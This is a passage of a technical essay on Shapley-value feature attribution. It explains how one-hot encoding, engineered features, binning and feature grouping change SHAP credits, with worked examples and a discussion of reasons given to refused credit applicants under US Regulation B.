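Suppose the customer being explained lives in a city and the background customer lives in a village. The combined row is possible only if its city and village columns come from the same customer. If only the city column is known, the row has a 1 for both city and village. If only the village column is known, the row has a 0 in all three columns. In half of all coalitions, exactly one of the two columns is known, so the row is impossible. The fraction is the same for any number of categories, as long as the two customers are in different ones. The Adult data have eight categorical features, and if two people differ in all eight,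 only one coalition in 256 avoids an impossible row.

These rows do little harm in an additive model, since the effects of two categories add up, but a tree's output for them can have nothing to do with real people. In the premium example, suppose we know only that the customer doesn't live in a town, and we take the other values from someone who does. The resulting row has no home location. Because it is marked as neither village nor town, the second tree gives it the city charge. This raises the expected charge to 25 when only the town column is known, which is why that column gets a credit of 10.

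The conditional function never uses such rows. Amoukou and colleagues set the encoded model's output to 0 for a person with two categories, but any other number would give the same conditional credits.

Other explanation methods can also produce impossible rows. Patel describes this for LIME, which fits a simple linear model to random variations of the row being explained. If LIME varies the one-hot columns independently, some variations have two occupations and others have none.

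Averaged background data cause a related problem even when occupation is a single column of category numbers. KernelSHAP users often shorten the background data by replacing groups of similar rows with their averages. The average of several category numbers may be a fraction that matches no category, which Patel's encoder would turn into a row with no occupation. Patel therefore used 40 real training rows. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) describes another solution, which is to round each averaged value to the nearest value in the data. This always produces a real category, but not necessarily a typical one. For example, categories 2 and 8 average to 5, and category 5 may have nothing in common with either.

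### What the software does

Current software can give each categorical feature one score by adding the scores of its one-hot columns, treating those columns as one player, or including the encoder in the model.

Adding the one-hot columns' scores is the simplest method, and it works with the fast TreeSHAP algorithms. Seldon's *Source code for alibi.explainers.shap_wrappers* shows that Alibi, an open-source explanation library, includes a function for this. Hwang and colleagues add the scores to estimate the total effect of race in their XGBoost models. Such models can easily combine several columns of one feature with other features, so the totals may be inaccurate.

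The second method treats the columns as a group. *groupShapley* (2021) recommends this for one-hot columns and provides it in the R package shapr. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) extends the fast interventional algorithm to groups, with one-hot columns as an important application. The extended algorithm replaces all the columns of a group together, so no row has two categories or none. Analysts who use tree models can therefore compute a correct total quickly, at least for the interventional function.

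In the third method, the explainer works with the original features and the encoder runs inside the model. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* and Patel both use this method. Each time the explainer changes a person's occupation, it replaces one whole category with another, and the encoder produces valid columns. The method works with any model, but it usually requires a general explainer such as KernelSHAP, which can be much slower than TreeSHAP.

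Seldon states in the documentation for its Alibi library that these methods give the same results. Its demonstration uses a logistic regression trained on the Adult data, where dummy encoding turns 12 features into 49 columns, and explains the model's predictions for 26 people. Grouping the columns and putting the encoder inside the model produce the same ranking and very similar scores. Those two methods should agree for any model, apart from sampling error, according to the result of Filom and colleagues. The demonstration doesn't test summing the columns' scores. The sum would probably have come close too, because a logistic regression explained on the log-odds scale has few interactions. In a GitHub report titled *KernelShap redundant/incorrect API for OHE of the categorical features*, a user objects to Alibi offering both grouping and summation.

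Grouping and internal encoding also reduce the number of players. Twelve features have 4,096 coalitions, few enough to list, while 106 columns have about 8 × 10³¹. Redelmeier, Jullum and Aas (2020), in *Explaining predictive models with mixed features using Shapley values*, give the added computation as the main drawback of one-hot encoding for conditional Shapley values. They instead estimate the conditional function from the categories themselves. For each coalition, their method builds a tree that predicts the unknown features from the known ones, finds the leaf that matches the person whose prediction is being explained, and samples training rows from that leaf. Each sample takes all its unknown values from a single row, so they are consistent with one another.

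Internal encoding ensures that each person has exactly one occupation and one education level, but an interventional explainer can still pair a surgeon's occupation with a primary-school education.

In *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models*, Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026) avoid encoding by splitting a model's output into separate effects for single features and combinations of features. They object that one-hot encoding creates "fictitious interactions" between the new columns. For example, the city column equals (1 − village) × (1 − town), so an effect of home alone can look like an interaction between village and town. Their method keeps home as one feature and divides each joint effect equally among the features involved. When the features are independent, the resulting credits are the usual SHAP values. The method also works when features are dependent,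 but if some combinations of categories never occur, more than one decomposition can fit the model. Ferrere and colleagues then prefer the one with the simplest effects, so the credits again depend partly on a choice that the model's predictions don't determine.

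## Engineered, derived and binned features

One-hot encoding is only one of the steps that turn a single quantity into several players. Analysts also add columns calculated from the ones they already have, a practice called feature engineering. A bank that stores each customer's card balance at the end of every month might add:

- lags, such as the balances one, two and three months ago
- rolling averages, such as the mean balance over six months
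- ratios, such as the balance divided by the credit limit
- products, such as the balance times the number of missed payments

Averages, ratios and products add no information beyond the columns they are computed from, and lags add little if the balance changes slowly. Shapley attribution still counts each of these features as a separate player.

### How derived columns overlap

Suppose a customer's balances in consecutive months have a correlation of 0.95, and the correlation shrinks by the same factor for each further month. The latest balance then has a correlation of 0.77 with the balance five months earlier and 0.93 with the average of all six. The six balances determine the average exactly, so under the conditional value function the average contributes nothing if it joins after all of them. This happens in only one seventh of the orders. In the others, the average can receive credit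 that would have gone to the monthly balances.

A ratio can be redundant without being a near-duplicate of any single column. For example, a dataset might contain the logarithms of an applicant's debt, income and debt-to-income ratio, where the third is the first minus the second. If log debt and log income are independent and have equal variance, the log ratio has a correlation of 0.71 with log debt and −0.71 with log income. A filter that removes columns with correlations above 0.9 would keep all three, even though any two of them determine the third.

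A model can therefore use the ratio directly or subtract log income from log debt and make the same predictions. If an applicant's log debt and log income are both one unit above average, the ratio and the prediction are average. The interventional credits are 0 for every column if the model uses the ratio, but 1 for debt, −1 for income and 0 for the ratio if it uses log debt and log income. The conditional credits are 0.5 for debt, −0.5 for income and 0 for the ratio in both models. If the ratio were not a player, the conditional credits would be 1 for debt and −1 for income.

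### A payment history that falls down the list

Suppose a lender refuses an applicant whose poor payment history lowers the score by 60 points and whose short time in the current job lowers it by 20, both compared with the average applicant. The two features are independent and the model adds their effects. If payment history is a single column, it ranks first.

The lender's analysts now record payment history in five columns: late payments in the past 6, 12 and 24 months, the time since the last late payment, and the longest delay. We assume that these columns carry almost the same information and that the model spreads its weight evenly over them.

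| History columns | Points lost per history column | Points lost for time in job | Best rank of a history column |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 60 | 20 | 1 |
| 2 | 30 | 20 | 1 |
| 3 | 20 | 20 | Tied for 1 |
| 4 | 15 | 20 | 2 |
| 5 | 12 | 20 | 2 |

With four or more history columns, time in the job ranks first, although history still costs 60 points in total.

Miroshnikov and colleagues prove a general version of this split for the conditional value function. If n columns measure one hidden quantity with noise, and the model's output changes smoothly, each column's credit approaches 1/n of the total as the noise shrinks. Interventional credits split this way only if the model spreads its weight across the columns, which a lasso may not do.

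They also found the pattern in real data on credit-card defaults. Six columns were bill amounts from successive months, which are lags of one quantity. In a boosted-tree model, the customer's credit limit ranked above each bill column but below the six together. These credits came from a variant of the Shapley value, so they aren't ordinary SHAP values. The variant divides the total among groups of dependent columns and then within each group, so it still splits one quantity's credit among the six columns.

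Miroshnikov and colleagues also used a score based on mutual information to measure how strongly each credit was related to the model's output. The score for the bills as a group was about the average of the six separate scores, so dividing the credit didn't weaken this relationship. An analyst can therefore still learn a good deal about the prediction from a column that ranks low.

### Reasons for refusing credit

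In the United States, a ranking of this kind can affect what lenders tell refused applicants. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to give specific reasons for a refusal. Under the official interpretation published by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), *Comment for 1002.9*, a lender must disclose the principal reasons. The CFPB sets no fixed number but considers more than four unlikely to help the applicant. The reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender may not omit any factor that was a principal reason.

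The lender doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so it can simply give "length of residence" as a reason. But according to the regulation quoted in America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, the lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

Recent policy changes have left this duty in place. In May 2025, the CFPB withdrew a 2022 circular on credit decisions based on complex algorithms (listed in its *Withdrawn Guidance*), but the duty comes from the regulation itself. Amendments to Regulation B took effect on July 21, 2026. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three changes, which concern disparate impact, the discouragement of applicants and special-purpose credit programs.

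Suppose the lender reports the four columns that lowered the applicant's score the most. If four independent features lower it by 20, 18, 16 and 14 points, the five payment history columns, at 12 points each, rank fifth to ninth. The notice then omits payment history, which accounts for 60 of the 128 points lost.

The opposite problem arises if history lowers the score by 120 points. Each of its five columns then accounts for 24 points, so history fills all four places. The applicant sees four versions of one reason and none of the others.

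Whether the first notice breaks the rule depends on what counts as a factor. The CFPB doesn't say in its comment whether five columns about payment history are one factor or five. Its examples, such as "length of residence" and "age of automobile", are quantities an applicant would recognize, which fits better with treating payment history as one factor.

The same problem can arise without Shapley values. The CFPB accepts a method that finds the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for all applicants. In a scorecard that adds up points, this shortfall is the size of the factor's interventional credit when all applicants are the background data. The method gives the same 12 and 20 points as in the example when applied to each column separately. Another accepted method compares the applicant with people who scored at or slightly above the passing mark, which amounts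 to choosing different background data.

Conditional credits carry a further risk here because an input that has no effect on the model's output can still receive credit, while the CFPB says that the reasons must relate only to factors actually scored. A lender that used these credits would need to check that the model relied on each factor before naming it.

### Products and impossible rows

Kumar and colleagues use a product column to show a different problem with engineered features. Their example has two standard normal features, X₁ and X₂, and a third feature, X₃ = X₁·X₂. To calculate the interventional value when only X₁ and X₂ are known, one draws X₃ from the background data. The drawn value almost never equals X₁·X₂, so the model has to predict for a row unlike any in its training data, and its output depends on how it extrapolates.

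The effect on the credits can be large. Assume X₁ and X₂ are independent, and take the row with X₁ = 1, X₂ = 2 and X₃ = 2. The four models below give the same output on every possible row, and their average prediction is 0, so the credits for this row sum to 2.

| Model | Interventional credit of X₁ | X₂ | X₃ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x₃ | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| x₁·x₂ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (x₃ + x₁·x₂)/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
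| x₃ + (x₃ − x₁·x₂)² | −2 | 1 | 3 |

In the last model, the squared term is 0 whenever the identity holds. But if only X₁ and X₂ are known, the term averages 5 over the background values of X₃, so the expected output is 5 although the actual prediction is 2. Multiplying the squared term by 10 changes the credits to −20, 10 and 12 without changing any prediction on real data.

The conditional function never uses these rows, and it gives 1/3, 1/3 and 4/3 for all four models. The product column still reduces the credit of the original features. Calculating the product inside the model, as with an encoder for categories, means X₃ is no longer a player, and the original features receive 1 each under either value function.

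Ratios and rolling averages raise the same difficulty. An interventional calculation can combine three monthly balances of 100 with a three-month average of 900.

### Binning removes information

Binning replaces exact values with ranges, such as ages 20 to 39. If the ranges stay in one column, the number of players doesn't change, so binning causes no dilution. It does remove information, because everyone in a range now has the same value, so the earlier result about invertible recodings doesn't apply. Giving each range its own one-hot column loses the same information and also causes dilution, because it adds players.

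Suppose ages are spread evenly from 20 to 80 and a model adds one point for each year of age. The average age is 50, so a person's credit for age is their age minus 50. Now suppose we split the ages into three equal ranges and replace each age with the midpoint of its range (30, 50 or 70).

| Age | Credit with exact age | Credit with three ranges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 22 | −28 | −20 |
| 39 | −11 | −20 |
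| 41 | −9 | 0 |
| 59 | 9 | 0 |

Binning changes the global score little, from 15 to 13.3, but some individual credits rise and others fall. If another feature has a credit of −5 for both the 39-year-old and the 41-year-old, age ranks first for both before binning. After binning, it ranks first for the younger person but second for the older one. Narrower ranges have less effect, and with ten ranges of six years each, nobody's credit changes by more than 3.

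### Retraining with age and race in groups

Hwang and colleagues tested binning on ACS Income, a dataset drawn from the American Community Survey. They used 46,144 records from Virginia in 2018 to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Five of the eight features are categorical, and the researchers one-hot encoded those. They trained an XGBoost model on exact ages, then trained new models with age grouped into ranges of equal width or ranges containing equal numbers of people.

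With five or ten ranges, age moved by as many as 20 places in some people's rankings. Among people for whom age had ranked first, it often dropped three to five places. Age's average score rose with the number of ranges, as expected if finer ranges give the model more information.

A lower score in these tests may be accurate, because the model itself is different. A model trained on three broad age ranges can't distinguish between people within a range, so it may rely more on other features. The tests do show that a choice made during data preparation can change which feature appears to have determined the outcome of a person's case.

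Merging categories had a similar effect. Hwang and colleagues began with four racial categories, White, Black, Asian and Other, then kept one separate at a time and merged the other three. After they retrained the model, race had a lower average score in every version. Keeping only White separate lowered the average slightly but greatly reduced the share of people for whom race ranked first.

Keeping only Asian as a separate category reduced both figures substantially. But among the few people for whom race still ranked first, its average score was higher than with all four categories. A feature's overall average can therefore fall while its effect on a small group grows.

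In a separate test on public health insurance data, Hwang and colleagues kept the model fixed and changed only the categories passed to the explanation. In one case, merging two categories brought race's importance close to zero. They warn that people can also make such choices deliberately to hide a feature's role, and recommend auditing data preparation as well as the model.

### A frozen model and a baseline for noise

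Patel examined binning without retraining. He trained a random forest of 200 trees on the UCI Adult data. For 120 people from the test set, he then replaced each age with the midpoint of its range before passing it to the forest. He tried 3, 5 and 10 ranges, using both ranges of equal width and ranges with equal numbers of people, and compared the KernelSHAP credits with those for exact ages.

KernelSHAP samples coalitions at random, so its results change slightly from run to run. Patel measured this noise by explaining the unchanged data again with different random seeds. The median change in age's credit was 0.00036 in predicted probability. Dividing age into three equal-width ranges changed its credit by a median of 0.0215, about 59 times the noise. With ten ranges that each held the same number of data points, the median change was 0.0009, or 2.4 times the noise.

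Patel called a change large if it exceeded 95% of the changes caused by noise alone. Depending on the age ranges, between 45% and 94% of people had a large change in age's credit while their predicted class stayed the same. The predicted class changed for only 0.8% to 5.8% of people. The forest's AUC, a measure of how well it ranks high earners above others, never fell below 0.910, compared with 0.914 for exact ages. A model's accuracy after a change in data preparation is therefore a poor test of whether its explanations have stayed the same.

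"Large" here means large compared with very small noise. A typical change of 0.0009 is less than a tenth of a percentage point in the predicted probability, and few applicants or auditors would care about it. The change of 0.0215 with three wide ranges is more serious, especially for anyone who reads the scores as amounts.

Binning hardly changed the rankings. Patel used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, to compare the order of all 12 features before and after binning. The median was at least 0.979 under every set of ranges, and the three highest-ranked features stayed the same for the typical person.

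### Why the two studies differ on rankings

Retraining is one likely reason the results differ. Hwang and colleagues trained new models, which could shift their reliance from age to other features, while Patel's forest kept the same rules throughout. Patel also trained a second forest on binned ages and explained its predictions for 60 people. The typical change in age's share of the credit was about twice as large as in the fixed forest with five age ranges that each held the same number of people. But retraining can't be the whole explanation, because Hwang and colleagues also give an example with a fixed model in which binning moved age from first to fifth place for one person.

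The possible size of a shift also depends on how many entries are ranked. With eight features, a shift of 20 places is possible only if the ranking lists one-hot columns separately. Many of those columns may have scores near zero, so a small change in age's score could move it past several of them. Patel encoded the categories inside the model and ranked 12 whole features, which limits any shift to 11 places.

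The studies also summarize the rankings differently. Hwang and colleagues followed the rank of age and reported its largest shifts, whereas Patel's main measure covers the whole list for a typical person. If one of 12 features moves m places and the others keep their order, the rank correlation is

1 − m(m + 1)/286

Moving one feature two places gives a correlation of 0.979, the lowest median that Patel found. Even a drop of five places, like the larger of the frequent drops in the other study, would leave the correlation at 0.895. But Patel also reports that when age was binned into three equal-width ranges, it moved at least one place for 80% of people, so the correlation across the whole list partly hides changes in the binned feature.

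The datasets and models also differ, and Patel studied only 120 people. He found that binning can leave rankings nearly unchanged in one frozen forest, which is compatible with large shifts in retrained models with longer lists.

### Binning before a frozen model changes the input

Hwang and colleagues introduce binning with an example of four loan applicants. Ann is 30 and Bob is 40, and both have a bachelor's degree. The model rejects Ann and approves Bob. If age is recorded only as under 50 or at least 50, their rows become identical, and no model given those rows could treat Ann and Bob differently. Keeping the original model requires replacing each range with a specific age that the model can take as input, but this may not be the applicant's real age.

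Patel proves that, for KernelSHAP, binning in this way is exactly equivalent to explaining the original model for a different input. Let q be the step that replaces an age with the midpoint of its range and leaves everything else alone. For each coalition S, KernelSHAP builds a row from the person's known values x_S and the remaining values of a background row b. Its age comes either from the person or from the background row. It makes no difference whether one combines the two rows and then bins the age, or bins both ages and then combines the rows:

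q(x_S, b_rest) = (q(x)_S, q(b)_rest)

Explaining the model that includes the binning step for the original person therefore gives every coalition the same value as explaining the original model for the binned person against binned background data. The Shapley values must also be the same. Patel checked this for 12 people under two sets of ranges and found no difference.

With three equal-width ranges, everyone younger than about 41 is assigned an age of 29.2. A 40-year-old's new explanation is therefore the original model's explanation for a 29.2-year-old, compared with people whose ages have also changed. Because KernelSHAP is explaining two different inputs, some of the change in credit may reflect a real change in how the model responds. An experiment with a frozen model can't separate this from the effect of the representation. People with larger changes in age's credit tended to have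 larger changes in predicted probability, with rank correlations between 0.42 and 0.76.

The proof works because binning uses only one column, so it fails for a product of two columns, such as X₃ = X₁X₂. This identity always holds if X₃ is calculated after combining values of X₁ and X₂ from two people. Calculating X₃ for each person before combining their rows can break it, as in Kumar and colleagues' example.

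## Treating several features as one player

Feature engineering can turn one payment history into five columns, which then split the credit for it. An analyst can undo the split by treating the five columns as a single player, so that every coalition contains either all of them or none.

To define the group value, divide the features into g groups so that each feature belongs to exactly one. For a set T of groups, let v(T) be the value of the coalition of all the features in those groups. The group value of G is then

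φ_G = Σ over sets T of other groups of [ |T|! (g − |T| − 1)! / g! ] · [ v(T ∪ G) − v(T) ]

where |T| is the number of groups in T, however many features they contain. The summed value of G is the sum of φⱼ over the features j in G, calculated with every feature as a separate player.

The two values average over different orders of joining. An outsider can join between two members of G when the features are separate players, but not when G is one player, because its members then always join together.

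If C is a copy of B, then v({B, C}) = v({B}) and v({A, B, C}) = v({A, B}). Treating B and C as one player therefore restores the game as it was before the copy, so A gets its original credit and the merged player gets B's. In the earlier AND example, the group value of B and C is 0.495, while their separate values add up to only 0.36.

Grouping exact copies also fixes the interventional credits. A background row always supplies B and C together, so their values always match. The four earlier models that match A AND B on all real rows had different interventional credits, but with B and C grouped, A and the group each receive 0.495 in all four.

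### When the two values agree

In *groupShapley*, Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas prove that the group value equals the summed value under two conditions:

- The model is additive across the groups, so that f(x) is a sum of functions f_G(x_G), one for each group.
- The groups are independent of one another. Features within a group may depend on each other in any way.

The proof is short. Under these conditions, features outside G carry no information about f_G. Take any order of the individual features and follow the part of v that comes from f_G. It starts at the average, E[f_G(X_G)], and ends at f_G(x_G), and only members of G can change it. Their contributions therefore add up to

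f_G(x_G) − E[ f_G(X_G) ]

in every order, and so also on average. If G joins as a single player, it makes the same contribution in one step. Both values therefore equal this difference.

The example of the refused loan applicant meets both conditions, so the five history columns, worth 12 points each, add up to the original 60.

Jullum and colleagues also prove that, under the same conditions, each feature's own Shapley value equals its Shapley value in a game for f_G alone. The formula for a feature in a group of four then has eight terms, no matter how many other features the model uses.

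The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. As with one-hot columns, a gap between the two values requires a joint piece that includes at least two members of one group and a feature outside it, so pairwise interactions create no gap if the features are independent.

### How large the gap can be

Jullum and colleagues simulated ten normally distributed features and compared the group value with the summed value for 100 rows. They divided the features in two ways, first into three groups of four, four and two, and then into five pairs. They scaled every model's output to a standard deviation of 1, then averaged the absolute difference between the two values over the groups for each row.

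In their first experiment, every pair of features had the same correlation, which ranged from 0 to 0.9. The models were linear, with or without added products of two features. The gap grew with the correlation and was larger with three groups than with five. Products of features from different groups did not increase it, which is what the argument about pairs would predict for independent features.

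The second experiment replaced the linear terms with cosines and the products with non-linear interactions. Without interactions, or with interactions only within groups, the results resembled those for the linear models. With interactions between groups, the gap was large even for independent features and didn't grow as correlation increased.

This last result is puzzling because the interactions still involved only two features at a time, so the exact gap should be zero for independent features. The reported gap may come from estimation error, since the researchers calculated each conditional expectation from 1,000 random samples and the interaction terms include squares that can produce extreme values. The result isn't good evidence that the two definitions differ in such a model.

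The third experiment held the correlation within groups at 0.87 and varied the correlation between groups. A weak correlation between groups produced only a small gap. With three groups, any increase in that correlation widened the gap, while with five groups only a strong correlation did. The highest setting, 0.9, made features in different groups more correlated than features in the same group, so it shows what happens when features are grouped poorly.

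The paper reports the gap sizes only in log-scale plots, but a smaller case is easy to calculate. Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be standard normal features with pairwise correlation ρ, and let f = x₃. Let x₁ and x₂ form one group, and let (1, 1, 1) be the row to explain under the conditional value function. The prediction is 1 and the average prediction is 0.

| ρ | Summed value of x₁ and x₂ | Group value of x₁ and x₂ | Credit of x₃ with x₁ and x₂ grouped |
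| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.77 |
| 0.7 | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| 0.9 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The gap is negligible up to a correlation of about 0.3. At 0.7 and above, the summed value gives more than half the credit to two features that the model doesn't use, whereas the group value never gives them more credit than it gives x₃.

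### Fewer players, less computation

Grouping also makes exact calculation possible for models with many features. The Shapley formula has 2⁴⁹ terms per feature when 50 features are treated separately, but only 2⁴, or 16, terms per group when the same features are placed in five groups. Summing the separate Shapley values within each group does not reduce the computation, because all 50 values must be calculated first. Even with grouping, the analyst must estimate v for each remaining coalition, which can be difficult under the conditional function when the groups contain many features.

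Jullum and colleagues demonstrate the method on a public car insurance dataset with 10,302 records and 23 features. They trained a random forest of 500 trees to predict whether a customer had made a claim, and grouped the features into personal information, track record and car information. Using three groups instead of 23 separate features reduces the number of coalitions from about 8.4 million to eight.

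The average predicted probability of a claim was 0.273. Personal information raised the prediction most for a single mother of four who drives 27 miles to work and has two children who drive. Track record raised it most for a father with ten points on his driving record and a recently revoked licence. For a 60-year-old doctor with a red sports car and three recent claims, personal information lowered the prediction, but his track record and, to a lesser extent, his car raised it. All three feature groups (personal information, track record and car) lowered the prediction for a 50-year-old woman who drives a minivan and had no previous claims.

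These explanations are easy to read and seem plausible, but the example doesn't compare them with summed values or a different grouping, so it can't show how much they depend on the choice of groups.

### Grouping by meaning or by dependence

Jullum and colleagues describe two ways to form groups. An analyst can group features with a similar meaning or source. For house prices, they suggest separate groups for the house itself, luxury amenities, location, surroundings and past sales. The analyst can also measure how strongly the features depend on one another and group the most dependent ones. Jullum and colleagues see "no gold standard" and suggest explaining the same prediction with several groupings.

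More recent work uses both approaches. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) defines Shapley values for features that may each consist of many variables, such as a patient's gene-expression profile. *Correlation-Aware Feature Attribution Based Explainable AI* (2025) also scores sets of features, but with a measure other than the Shapley value. Its groups can come from domain knowledge such as medical codes, from clustering, or from the structure of the model. In the *shapr* software, users define the groups by supplying a named list of the features in each one.

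Grouping by dependence requires a measure of dependence. The usual correlation coefficient detects only linear relationships, so Miroshnikov and colleagues use the maximal information coefficient (MIC), which other researchers had developed to detect relationships of any shape. Their procedure has four steps:

1. For each pair of features, lay a grid over their scatter plot and calculate how much information a point's column gives about its row. Divide this by the logarithm of the number of rows or columns, whichever is smaller. The MIC is the highest result that any grid can achieve. It is 0 if the features are independent and never exceeds 1.
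2. Define the distance between two features as 1 − MIC.
3. Start with every feature in its own cluster and repeatedly merge the two closest clusters. The distance between two clusters is the average distance between a feature in one and a feature in the other. The mergers form a tree, and the height of each branching point is the distance at which the merger happened.
4. Choose a cut-off height. Features that have merged below it form a group.

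Miroshnikov and colleagues tested this on seven artificial features. X₀ is spread evenly around zero, and X₁, X₂ and X₃ are noisy versions of its square, its sine and half its value. X₄ is independent of the rest. X₅ and X₆ are the two coordinates of points on a noisy circle. With a cut-off of 0.7, the MIC tree recovered exactly three groups: X₀ to X₃, X₄ alone, and X₅ with X₆. A tree built from ordinary correlations, with the same cut-off, joined only X₀ and X₃ and left the other five features separate. The square of X₀, for example, has no linear correlation with X₀ because it is equally large on both sides of zero.

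The MIC compares only two features at a time, so it can miss redundancy among three. Let X₁ and X₂ be independent fair coin flips, recorded as 1 or −1, and let X₃ be their product. Every pair is independent and has an MIC of 0, yet any two of the features determine the third. Someone who knows that X₃ was computed from X₁ and X₂ would see the redundancy.

### Independent groups end the dispute over value functions

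Grouping by dependence has the further advantage that the conditional and interventional group values are equal if the groups are independent. Miroshnikov and colleagues prove this for any model, additive or not. The two value functions agree because every coalition consists of whole groups, so the known features are always independent of the unknown ones.

Adding up the separate Shapley values of a group's features can give different totals under the interventional and conditional functions, even when the group is independent of the other features. In one of the paper's examples, f = x₂·x₃, every feature has mean zero, and x₃ is independent of x₁ and x₂. Suppose that x₁ is a copy of x₂ and the row being explained is (1, 1, 1). The values of x₁ and x₂ then sum to 1/2 under the interventional function and 1/3 under the conditional one, while their group value is 1/2 under both.

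The two group values should be close but not identical when dependence between groups is weak. Miroshnikov and colleagues tested this by comparing models with similar predictions. They generated 25,000 rows with two nearly redundant features and a third feature independent of both. The target depended on the second and third features. They then used different programs to train two boosted-tree models, whose predictions had a root-mean-square difference of about 0.09. One model almost ignored the first feature and the other relied on it heavily, so the interventional credits of the two redundant features differed between the models by 0.181 and 0.186. When the pair was treated as one player, its credit differed by only 0.052.

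They also trained five models with the same program on data with different amounts of noise, and compared each with the true formula. The first feature's interventional credit differed from its true value of 0 by 0.067 to 0.674, while the pair's group value was off by at most 0.044. All five models made similar predictions, so most of the larger differences came from how each model divided its reliance between the two interchangeable columns.

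The same result held, but more weakly, on real data about credit-card defaults. The researchers removed sex, marital status and age, trained two kinds of boosted trees on the remaining 20 features, and compared the models' group credits under increasingly broad groupings. With six groups, the total difference between the credits was about the same as the difference between the predictions. Grouping had less disagreement to remove because the dependence between features was less extreme and the two models were already similar.

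### Clustering in the SHAP library

The partition explainer in the Python library SHAP uses a clustering tree to credit features. It divides the total between the two main branches of the tree, then divides each branch's credit between its own branches, and continues down to single features. According to the documentation, a set of correlated features receives the credit it would have had as a group, if the tree puts those features together. With a balanced tree, the time needed for the exact calculation grows with the square of the number of features instead of exponentially.

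A separate SHAP tool prepares background data for tabular datasets and clusters the features by correlation by default. This default may miss non-linear dependence, as the correlation tree did in the example with seven features. SHAP's *Simple California Demo 2.0* builds and plots a tree for housing data, so users can check the clusters before explaining predictions.

For tabular data, a copy of the SHAP notebook on the partition explainer recommends the permutation explainer instead. When model evaluations are limited, the partition explainer often stops before it reaches single features and shares a cluster's credit among the cluster's features. That works well for neighbouring pixels in an image but can be misleading for columns that merely belong to the same cluster. With unlimited evaluations, both explainers give the same answer.

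### Grouping features that are not copies

Suppose three independent features D, E and F are worth 1 together and nothing if any of them is missing. Each receives 1/3 as a separate player. If an analyst groups D with E, F's share rises to 1/2, as in the joint-bargaining paradox.

Grouping B with its copy C is easier to justify because deleting C would lose no information. The game without C is therefore a natural standard, and the group gets the same credit that B gets in that game. D, E and F each carry information of their own, so there is no smaller table to compare with, and whether F should get 1/3 or 1/2 depends on the question asked.

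A full clustering tree makes this problem worse, because it eventually joins every feature to others, related or not. Suppose four independent features are all needed for a payoff of 1. If the tree adds them one at a time, dividing the credit through the tree gives 1/2 to the last feature added, 1/4 to the one before it and 1/8 to each of the first two. A balanced tree gives each feature 1/4. When the features are unrelated, chance variation in the data can determine which tree the program builds.

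One answer is to group only features that are close to being copies. Where the number of features allows, an analyst can also calculate the group value and the summed value. If they agree, this grouping hasn't moved credit between the group and the other features. If they differ, as they do for D and E, the analyst should report the difference in the explanation.

Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) go further in *Faithful Group Shapley Value* and argue for the summed value. They study payments to companies that supply training data, where the players are data points and v is the performance of a model trained on them. If each company counts as one player, a company can often raise its total by dividing its data among subsidiaries, a tactic they call a "shell company attack". They prove that splitting raises the total on average if each extra data point helps less than the one before and this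 decline gradually slows.

To prevent this, they add an axiom of faithfulness, under which a group's credit can't depend on how anyone else's data are grouped. The summed value is the only rule that satisfies this axiom together with versions of the four usual ones. When every data point is its own group, each receives its ordinary Shapley value. If the points in a set S are then merged and the others are left alone, the others keep their credits by faithfulness. By efficiency, S receives the rest, which is the sum of its members' Shapley values.

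Their argument is convincing for data points, because the list of points is fixed and the companies can only regroup them. Columns are less suitable as basic units because they can be copied. Faithfulness keeps B's total the same when someone regroups the other columns, but adding a copy of B can still change the summed value, as in the AND model. The group value of B and its copy doesn't change. The summed value therefore suits cases where the columns record distinct facts and everyone accepts them as the units, and the group value suits cases where several columns record one fact.

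### Large and small groups

Once groups are the players, the symmetry axiom applies to groups. Two groups with the same marginal contributions receive equal credit even if one contains a single feature and the other contains 13.

An analyst wants this when the larger group consists of copies, because recording a quantity 13 times shouldn't make it count for more. It is less helpful when the features are distinct. Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensions of Power*, point out that a group can score highly because its members have a strong joint effect or because it contains several features that matter individually. In an additive model, ten independent features worth 1 each form a group worth 10, so a reader who sees only the group values can't distinguish it from a single feature worth 10.

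*GRASP* (2026), a method for selecting features in patient data, averages the global SHAP scores of a group's members and applies a smaller penalty to groups with higher averages. Averaging stops a large group from scoring highly merely because it has many members, but it also brings back dilution. In the additive example with four versions of B, averaging ranks A above B, as the separate scores did.

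Weighting each group by its size, as Vidal-Puga does for merged players, creates the opposite problem. In the AND model, A and B share 0.81 of joint credit. If B counts double because it has a copy, it receives two thirds of that credit instead of half. Its total rises from 0.495 to 0.63, and A's falls to 0.36, although the copy adds no information.

It is better to leave the group values unadjusted and state how many features each group contains. Any correction for size requires judging how many separate facts the columns record, which can't be inferred from the number of columns.

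### Where to draw the line

Features can be dependent to any degree, so deciding which ones to group requires a cut-off. In the earlier example with f = x₃ and a correlation of 0.7, x₃ receives 0.49 when all three features are separate and 0.59 when x₁ and x₂ form a group. A small change in the cut-off can therefore move a tenth of the credit even when the model and data stay the same.

Miroshnikov and colleagues examined four possible cut-offs for the credit-card data: 0.46, 0.49, 0.62 and 0.77. These divided the 20 features into 15, 12, 10 and 6 groups, respectively. At 0.49, the six monthly bill amounts formed one group, but the six repayment-status columns formed three separate pairs. A lender might reasonably treat all six columns as one reason, the customer's repayment record. The cut-off would then split that reason into three, which the grouping was meant to prevent.

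A feature can also belong naturally to two groups. Take the earlier columns for log debt, log income and the log of their ratio. Suppose debt and income are independent, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the model's output is the log ratio. For an applicant whose log debt is one unit above average and whose log income is one unit below, the prediction is 2 units above average. Under the conditional value function, the credits depend on where the ratio goes:

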